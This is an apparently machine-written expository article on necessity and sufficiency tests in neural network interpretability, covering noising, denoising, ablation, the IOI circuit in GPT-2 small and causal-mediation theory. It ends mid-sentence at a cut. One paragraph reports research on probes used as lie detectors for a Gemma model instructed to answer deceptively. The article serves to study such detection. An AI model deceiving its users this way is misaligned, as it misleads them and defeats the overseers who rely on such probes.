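# Necessity and sufficiency tests of neural network mechanisms

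## Two questions about a component: is it needed, and is it enough?

Necessity and sufficiency tests are experiments in which a researcher intervenes on a neural network while it runs to learn how one part affects a behavior. In a necessity test, the researcher removes or corrupts the part and checks whether the behavior goes away. In a sufficiency test, the researcher restores, isolates or activates the part and checks whether the behavior appears. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs and where. When researchers in that field say that a part "does" something, their evidence is usually one of these two tests.

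The two questions can have different answers. If a room is lit by two lamps, switching off the left one leaves the room lit, so the left lamp is not needed. If both lamps are off, switching on only the left one lights the room, so it is enough. The fuse that serves both lamps is needed, because they go out without it, but it is not enough, because a working fuse gives no light without bulbs. Someone who tested the left lamp only by switching it off would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with the light in the room.

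Neural networks contain both kinds of arrangement. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to one family of these experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish activity that is "sufficient to restore" a behavior from activity that is "necessary to maintain" it, and warn that neither implies the other.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

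The residual stream is the running vector at a token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Experimenters can therefore remove or replace one component's term in the sum without changing the other terms at that point.

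Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

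At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token. To measure a behavior with a single number, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A difference of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and each extra point multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 2.7.

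### The running example: indirect object identification

In the best-known test case, GPT-2 small reads the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* and set out to find the mechanism behind it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

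A simple recipe solves the task: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a behavior, that roughly follows this recipe. It has 26 attention heads in seven groups:

- Previous Token Heads copy information about each token to the position after it, so that "went" carries a trace of the first "John".
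- Duplicate Token Heads, working at the second "John", look back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction Heads arrive at the same signal by a different route, using the trace that the Previous Token Heads left on "went".
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the Name Mover Heads away from "John".
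- Name Mover Heads look back at the names from the final position and copy the one left over, "Mary", to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads do the reverse and push down the score of the name they look at, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup Name Mover Heads mostly stay out of the way, and take over the copying if an experimenter disables the regular Name Mover Heads.

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero. The three Name Mover Heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the four S-Inhibition Heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

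The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running while they studied it, but they also briefly tried disabling them. The model still did the task well without any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first was disabled. As with the two lamps, removing the layers one at a time would have wrongly suggested that the model needed almost none of them.

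Most experiments on a task like this need a clean prompt, which elicits the behavior, and a corrupted version of it, which does not. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer. The experimenter then copies activations between runs. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) tests necessity, and copying from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests sufficiency.

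What the experiment can find depends on what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that detect the language, but may miss those that retrieve the Colosseum's location, since they could be doing the same thing in both runs. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names and their positions and changes only which of them is the answer. The experiment therefore can't find a component that only detects that some name has occurred twice, because this is true of both prompts.

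### Lesion and stimulation

Neuroscientists have been running these two kinds of experiment since the nineteenth century. They damage a region of the brain to see what the animal can no longer do, or stimulate it to see what the animal does. *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* (Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015) recounts that lesion studies, such as Paul Broca's, and electrical stimulation were among the first techniques to show that different parts of the brain do different jobs.

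Stimulating the cortex and removing it soon gave conflicting answers, as *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) recounts. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied current to the cortex of dogs and found that different spots moved different parts of the body. David Ferrier extended the result to many other mammals. Stimulating this "motor cortex" was evidently enough to produce movement. But Friedrich Goltz had been removing large areas of cortex from dogs and found no lasting trouble with movement. Goltz and Ferrier each brought an animal to a medical congress in London in August 1881. Goltz's dog walked about and avoided obstacles, though it ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face. Ferrier's monkey, which had a small lesion in the motor cortex on one side, was severely paralyzed on the other side of its body.

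Ferrier won the debate, partly because an examination of the brains afterwards showed that the dog's lesions were smaller than expected, and a necessity test is unreliable when the removal is incomplete. But later experiments gave Goltz some support. When researchers removed the whole cortex from rats, cats and dogs, the animals kept much of their movement. In humans, damage to the motor cortex severely impairs movement. Stimulating the region moves muscles in all these species, but how much they need it varies greatly.

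Whether a component is needed also depends on the situation. Lopes and colleagues trained rats with and without motor cortex to cross an obstacle course. On predictable crossings, the rats with lesions did as well as the others on many measures, but they were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed under them. An experimenter who tested only predictable crossings would have concluded that the motor cortex was unnecessary for the task.

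Memory research has a similar case in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals do not need it to retrieve a memory, yet activating it was sufficient for retrieval. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* argues that such a region should be called *dispensable*, and only under the conditions of the experiment.

### The quarrel over "necessary and sufficient"

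Biologists often combine the two results in one phrase, and by one count "necessary and sufficient" appears in some 3,500 papers a year. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018) that this is a logical mistake that has done real damage. In formal logic, the phrase means that each condition implies the other, as when a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles. Experiments on genes and neurons almost never establish this kind of equivalence. Nature's editorial on the paper, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), gives the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* as an example. Biologists call *eyeless* necessary and sufficient for growing a retina, although a fly needs other genes as well as *eyeless* to grow one.

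On this view, the strict standard does harm because researchers stop considering neurons that fail it. The Mauthner cell, for example, drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, but it doesn't meet the official definition of a "command neuron", which requires a neuron to be both necessary and sufficient. The Yoshiharas suggest replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing" or, better still, stating what the experiment did and did not show.

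Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that takes a gene's function away and one that adds it, and not as definitions. The supposed fallacy disappears when the two results are stated in separate sentences. This seems right, and interpretability researchers mostly use the words the same way. Anderson and Sternberg also give a good reason to run both experiments. A car will not move without gasoline or without an accelerator pedal, so removal cannot tell the two apart. Adding more can, because pressing the pedal makes the car go faster and filling a half-full tank does not.

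They concede that when an experimenter silences a population of neurons in one experiment and activates it in another, different cells within the population may be responsible for the two results. The population as a whole is then both necessary and sufficient, but possibly none of its cells is both. The same can happen with a group of attention heads in a neural network.

A claim that a component is sufficient also depends on conditions that often go unstated. A brainstem structure may be called "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs to produce them. Grace Lindsay writes that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim" in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, an essay in The Transmitter about complex systems such as the brain. Lindsay points out that neuroscientists rarely know the state of everything downstream of the region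 they activate, so a slightly different setup may give a different result. Researchers who study language models can record everything downstream, but they still have to say what state the rest of the model was in.

### Why reading activations is neither test

A third option is to observe a network's activations without changing them. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods mainly by whether they observe a network or intervene in it. If a probe does well on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Biologists studying the body's daily clock had a similar problem. According to Anderson and Sternberg, they spent years on genes and proteins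 that rose and fell on schedule but were only driven by the clock, before others found a gene that was part of it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can mislead by recovering information that a model's task does not require. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for the same type of model fell to about 61 percent, still above chance.

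Intervening on a model can show whether it depends on a property that a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested necessity by removing properties such as part of speech from the representations inside the language model BERT and measuring how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it. The relation between readability and influence also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a concept's category could be read from all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded the category often had only a weak effect on the model's predictions.

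Probes can also mislead researchers about which layers affect a model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. They took an image with two objects and a copy with one object deleted, then swapped activations between the two runs at the location of the object both images shared. In the middle layers, this flipped the model's count, even though a probe read the count there poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the same kind of location more than 90 percent of the time, but swapping the activations had no effect.

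The gap matters for safety work, where people would like to use probes as lie detectors. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for features chosen at random. But it shifted the probe's output almost five times as much as removing the shared features did.

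## What the two tests measure in theory

Noising and denoising both copy an activation from one run of a model into another, but they measure different quantities and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

### The two experiments, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know what Name Mover Head 9.9 contributes to IOI, using the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt and the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie as the corrupted prompt. To noise the head, the researcher:

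1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of head 9.9
2. runs the model on the clean prompt and records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John"
3. runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites the output of head 9.9 with the saved one and lets all later layers compute as usual
4. subtracts the logit difference in step 3 from the one in step 2.

A large drop means that the model needed the head's clean output to keep preferring "Mary".

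To denoise the head, the researcher saves its output from the clean prompt and inserts it into a run on the corrupted prompt, which gives the model no reason to prefer either name. If the logit difference rises well above its value in the ordinary corrupted run, the head's clean output was enough to restore the preference for "Mary".

The later layers still run after the change, so both results include their response to it as well as the head's direct effect on the output.

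### The formulas

Let a be the clean input, a' the corrupted input and M the component. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean input, and Y(a) is the measured output on that input, such as the logit difference. Y(a, M(a')) is the output when the model runs on the clean input but M has its corrupted activation. The two effects are then:

- noising: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))
- denoising: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

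NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Here the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the intermediate variable is the component.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction effect:

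- INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')
- NIE = PIE + INT

The second line follows from the first by subtraction. INT is the component's effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, minus its effect when the rest is processing the corrupted one. A positive INT means the clean state of the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect, and a negative INT means it reduces that effect. In a transformer, information can always bypass the component, because the residual stream carries it past every head and every MLP layer.

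The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, Y(a) − Y(a'), is the sum of PIE, INT and the effect of the clean prompt with M held at its corrupted value. Noising includes all of INT in the component's effect, and denoising leaves it out. INT belongs jointly to the component and its surroundings, so there is no correct way to divide it between them. It isn't a measurement error, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as inflating or deflating the noising result.

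The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, introduced it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This is a denoising experiment, because the baseline is the untreated patient and only the intermediate variable, aspirin, takes its treated value. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls this quantity the *pure* indirect effect (PIE), and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version in which the patients do get the drug. Combining Pearl's formula with VanderWeele's terms therefore swaps necessity and sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's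 terms, as does the rest of this section.

### Three toy circuits

Three small circuits show how much the two effects can differ. In each circuit, components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output ranges from 0 (behavior absent) to 1 (behavior present). The experimenter patches only A.

| Circuit | Clean run | Clean run, A noised | Corrupted run, A denoised | Corrupted run | PIE | NIE | INT |
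|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit, like a lamp in the room with two lamps, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit. In Pearl's example of the AND case, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, giving it without the drug has no effect (PIE 0), and withholding it from the treated patient removes the whole recovery (NIE 1). The two tests agree only in the additive circuit.

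A component's noising effect can be read as its share of the behavior only in the additive case. In the OR circuit, the noising effects of A and B add up to 0, although noising both at once destroys the behavior. In the AND circuit, they add up to 2, although the most that noising can remove is 1.

Transformers can behave this way without built-in logic gates. Adding A and B and capping the total at 1 gives the OR circuit. Adding them, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with zero gives the AND circuit, which a single ReLU neuron can compute. The two tests can therefore give different results wherever a network adds signals and then saturates or applies a threshold.

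Heimersheim and Nanda use the same gates to show what a researcher will find by patching every component in turn. In an AND circuit, noising will find every component, but denoising will find only the output component. In an OR circuit, the results are reversed. (The passage in their guide on noising an OR circuit twice has "denoising" by mistake for "noising".) They suggest that AND structures occur where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where components work in parallel, as redundant backup heads do.

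An earlier and a later head form an AND structure only if the later head depends on both the earlier head and something else that the corruption has destroyed. If the later head depends only on the earlier one, restoring the earlier head also restores the later one, and the earlier head passes both tests.

### A cross-section or the whole circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component contributes. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

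Noising shows that all four parts are necessary: the two word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words), the head and the neuron. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient on its own. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output works because the saved value comes from a clean run, so it already reflects the effects of the head and both embeddings.

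The same difference appears when researchers patch connections instead of components. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring the behavior back. But when researchers noise every connection outside a chosen set, they must also keep the connection from the head to the neuron clean to preserve the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that all the relevant information passes through, while noising identifies the circuit's members.

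A sufficiency test can be easy to pass. Restoring the entire residual stream at the last position after the final layer always brings back the clean output, because the model computes its logits from that alone. This holds for every behavior, so it doesn't show how the model produces any particular one. A denoising result is informative only when the restored part is small or early enough that restoring it could easily have failed to bring back the clean output.

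The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the experimenter replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace". Restoring the head is now enough, because "Peace" still provides the other input required to activate the neuron. The head fails the sufficiency test with one set of corrupted prompts and passes it with another, although the model is the same.

### When the two tests agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction in a real transformer:

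- INT = δ<sub>M</sub>ᵀ H̄ δ<sub>B</sub>

Here δ<sub>M</sub> is the change in the component's output when the prompt switches from corrupted to clean, and δ<sub>B</sub> is the change in everything that bypasses the component. H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs, that measures how sharply the output curves as the residual stream changes. For a smooth version of the AND circuit, with output A × B, both changes are 1 and the relevant entry of H̄ is 1, so INT is 1, which matches the table.

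The interaction is zero if switching prompts leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if their effects on the output are additive, as they are when everything downstream is linear. It tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar, because both changes are small.

To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by average noising effect and then by average denoising effect. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

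| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
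| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corrupted prompt differs between them. The two tests identify nearly the same important heads when that prompt swaps the names, but their lists differ a great deal when it uses unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the lists for unrelated names have almost no heads in common.

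This also explains why Jesse Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that noising and denoising attention heads had about the same effects in a study of gender bias. They assumed that interactions were absent, but their corruption only replaced the pronoun "she" with "he", so the prompts were too similar for much interaction to appear. But such a small change also hides more components. For example, swapping only the names in IOI hides the induction heads.

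Artificial test cases can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Researchers often check their methods on transformers built from written programs by a compiler called Tracr, because they then know the right answer. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a trained language model.

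### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call the situation in an OR circuit overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes the standard example from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If only one of them had thrown, it would still have shattered. On the simplest counterfactual theory, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. A researcher who noises one component at a time is applying this theory, and will miss redundant causes in the same way.

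David Lewis gave the theory its modern form in 1973. In his version, one event depends causally on another only if it would happen if the other did and would not happen if the other did not. In the given circumstances, the first condition roughly corresponds to sufficiency and the second to necessity. Lewis also held that something can be a cause without passing this test, and Suzy's rock is evidently an example.

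In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Mueller gives the backup heads of the IOI circuit as an example. Mueller also writes that ordinary ablation would find the component that acts first and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss the first component too, because removing it would change nothing. In practice, backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so removing the first component still has some effect.

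Running both tests solves the problem of overdetermination, because each redundant component is enough by itself and denoising reveals it. Preemption is harder to detect, because a backup head may be completely silent whenever the main head works. Noising such a head on the clean prompt does nothing, because it wasn't contributing. Denoising it does nothing either, because the activation saved from the clean run is the silent one. PIE, NIE and INT are all zero, and the head looks irrelevant. To find it, a researcher has to disable the main head first. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but a pure backup would be harder to detect than an OR gate's inputs, which pass the denoising test.

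Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects more often add, so each component's share can be measured.

Counterfactual dependence also doesn't always carry over along a chain. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Similarly, a later head may depend on an earlier one, and the output on the later head, without the output depending on the earlier head.

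Mueller shows what this can hide in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An existing circuit for continuing numbered lists included an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not show how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring the feature's activation instead of the model's next-token scores, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. These affected the feature, but their effect on the final output was too small for them to appear in the original circuit.

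### The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency

Causal inference has its own measures of necessity and sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for a cause and an effect that each either occur or do not:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.
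- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the effect would have occurred with the cause, given that neither did occur.

A court deciding whether a chemical made someone ill wants to know the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that a person who was exposed and is ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. An official deciding whether to permit the chemical wants to know the probability of sufficiency (PS), the chance that exposure would make a healthy, unexposed person ill.

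The definitions of PN and PS start from different situations, as do noising and denoising. Noising starts from a run in which the component is in its clean state and the behavior occurs. Denoising starts from a run in which the component is in its corrupted state and the behavior doesn't occur. The share of clean prompts on which noising destroys the behavior therefore corresponds to PN, and the share of corrupted prompts on which denoising produces it corresponds to PS. For component A, PN is 0 and PS is 1 in the OR circuit, while PN is 1 and PS is 0 in the AND circuit.

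Tian and Pearl also define a combined measure, the probability that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. It is a weighted sum of PN and PS. If half the runs are clean and half corrupted, it is 0.5 for both the OR circuit and the AND circuit. A single score for "necessity and sufficiency" would therefore not distinguish these two circuits, which are the cases that most need distinguishing.

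For people, these quantities are hard to determine even from a perfect experiment. Suppose half the patients in a randomized trial recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case everyone who recovered on it would have recovered anyway, and PN is 0. Or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering, in which case nobody who recovered on it would have recovered without it, and PN is 1. The trial data are the same in both cases. Tian and Pearl prove that such data generally give only upper and lower limits, and that an exact value requires further assumptions, such as that the drug never does harm.

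A researcher can run each prompt through a network with and without the change and count how often the answer flips. The same comparison can't be made in a patient, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person.

### Needed how much, and compared with what?

Measurements of how much a component is needed are almost never 0 or 1. Noising a head may remove a tenth of the logit difference, or half of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe performance as a scale and suggest looking for a circuit that restores, say, 90 percent of the model's performance. They add that recovering 80 percent with 1 percent of the components is more impressive than recovering 90 percent with 10 percent.

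Redundancy is still a problem when effects are graded because, as Mueller points out, redundant components have small effects when researchers test them one at a time. Researchers also usually keep only the components above a chosen threshold, which turns the graded result back into a yes or no. The published circuit then omits a component just below the threshold, although it may differ very little from one just above.

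The result also depends on the replacement value. If a head writes the same constant vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, noising has no effect, because the corrupted activation is identical to the clean one, but replacing the output with zeros breaks the model. Both results are correct. Noising tests whether the behavior depends on how the head's output differs between the two prompts, while zeroing tests whether it depends on the head writing anything at all. When Wang and colleagues studied the IOI circuit, they replaced a head's output with its average over many corrupted prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the effects defined above don't strictly apply to this replacement, because no single input produces the average activation.

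"Head 9.9 is necessary for IOI" is therefore shorthand for the claim that, on a given set of prompts, replacing the head's output with a given value lowers a given output measure by a given amount.

### Is necessity out of reach?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that patching cannot establish necessity at all. Their argument relies on Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts causal questions into three levels. They illustrate the levels with refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests:

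- Association: do certain activations tend to accompany refusal? A probe can answer this.
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues used language models, under human oversight, to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

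In a typical case described by Joshi and colleagues, a researcher patches a set of components, finds that the model's output changes on average, and calls the set "the mechanism". This implies that the set is necessary for the behavior and that nothing else could produce it. But the experiment shows only that changing the set is enough to shift the output, and changing other pathways might shift it equally well. Calling the components necessary means that, on a particular input, the output would have been different without them. Joshi and colleagues hold that this is a counterfactual claim. To support it, a researcher must infer the unobserved factors behind the original outcome, change the variable of interest, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed. On their account, patching carries out only the second step and lacks the causal model that the other two require, so it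 identifies only a sufficient way to control the behavior.

This is partly right, because successful denoising does not show necessity, as the OR circuit proves. But noising, which is also a form of patching, tests necessity directly. Joshi and colleagues accept this to a degree, since they recommend running both tests as a practical step toward closing the gap.

The claim that necessity requires more than an intervention is much less convincing for a neural network than for patients. With patients, the difficulty comes from unobserved factors. Pearl notes that measuring these effects directly would mean testing the same people twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. With a network, the same weights and prompt give the same activations and logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any randomness in the choice of the next word comes after the logits. There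 are therefore no hidden factors to infer, and running the model again with the change shows its effect directly.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a proof of necessity would have to show that the output on a specific prompt changes when the components' activations are set to zero. This zero ablation on a single prompt takes one extra run.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats neural networks as deterministic causal models whose low-level causal facts are already known. It points out that researchers can manipulate networks "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike weather, brains or economies. Mueller, also a co-author of the paper by Joshi and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks.

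So noising can show that a component was necessary for the model's output on a given prompt and with a given replacement. Several of the objections still apply to the broader claims researchers make from such results.

One objection is that papers usually report the mean effect over many prompts, which can hide variation between them. A mean of zero could come from a component that never matters or from one that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. The average result of a drug trial can hide the same kind of variation, but here the researcher has the result for each prompt and has chosen not to report it. Publishing how the effects vary from prompt to prompt would answer the objection.

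Even in a deterministic network, "without the component" can mean several things. The researcher has to choose a replacement value and decide whether later layers may react to the change or must stay as they were. Each choice defines a different counterfactual. The result of each can be computed exactly, but the computation doesn't establish which counterfactual the claim was about.

The objection is strongest for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have answered differently if it had not noticed the repeated name." To test this claim, a researcher must first decide which activations amount to noticing the repeated name, and that hypothesis may be wrong. Geiger and colleagues see this as the central problem of the field, because anyone can know a network's low-level details, but it is hard to determine when a simple, human-readable algorithm describes them faithfully. For claims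 about concepts, researchers do need the kind of causal model that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

Neither test can show that a set of components is *the* mechanism, since another set might do equally well. Mueller points out that researchers would have to test every combination of components to be sure of finding the full mechanism. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone form about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> combinations.

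## Removal experiments: what ablation shows

To ablate a component of a transformer, such as an attention head, researchers overwrite its output with a value that carries little or no information about the prompt. They can't remove the component outright, because the later layers always read a residual stream of the same size. Researchers have tried several replacement values, and each removes something different.

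### What each kind of ablation inserts

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by multiplying each component's output by a gate of 1 or 0 before it reaches the residual stream. The weights don't change, but every later layer loses the component's contribution.

Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value, because later layers may rely on a head's usual output as a constant offset. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John", and later layers are tuned to the average of 5. Only the difference between 6 and 4 carries information about the answer. Replacing the output with 0 removes that difference, but it also shifts the residual stream by an average of 5, which never happens in normal use.

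Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. In this example, that average would be 5. The replacement deletes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on the choice of set.

In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, for example, a Duplicate Token Head signals that "John" has occurred before. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so replacing the head's output with its average over IOI sentences would remove very little of this signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, like the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. That average lacks the signal because no name is repeated.

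The same average has a different effect on a Name Mover Head, which writes the answer at the end of the sentence. The name varies across the three-name sentences, so the average deletes "Mary". But the head outputs some name in all of them, so the average keeps the information that a name comes next. To keep the grammar, Wang and colleagues averaged separately within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

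| Ablation | Value inserted | What it deletes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | everything the component writes | may add an abnormal offset |
| Mean over IOI sentences | average output on the task | which name is the answer | keeps the fact that a name was repeated |
| Mean over three-name sentences | average output without a repeated name | which name is the answer, and the fact that a name was repeated | keeps the fact that a name comes next |
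| Resample | output on another random prompt from the task | information about this prompt | adds information about the other prompt |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least harm | information about this prompt | keeps whatever is useful on every prompt |

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. If the original answer is "Mary", inserting a Name Mover Head's output from a sentence whose answer is "Alice" removes the head's support for "Mary" and also promotes "Alice". Counterfactual ablation is a variant in which the researcher chooses a second prompt that differs from the original only in the information of interest. This is the noising experiment described in the previous section.

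### When the inserted value does the damage

A drop in performance after ablation can be a false positive. The model may have failed because the inserted value was abnormal, not because it needed what the component normally writes.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) called the loss of information from ablation "deletion" and the damage from the inserted value "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. It can also combine conflicting information in a way that never occurred in training, which may make later activations incoherent.

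To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

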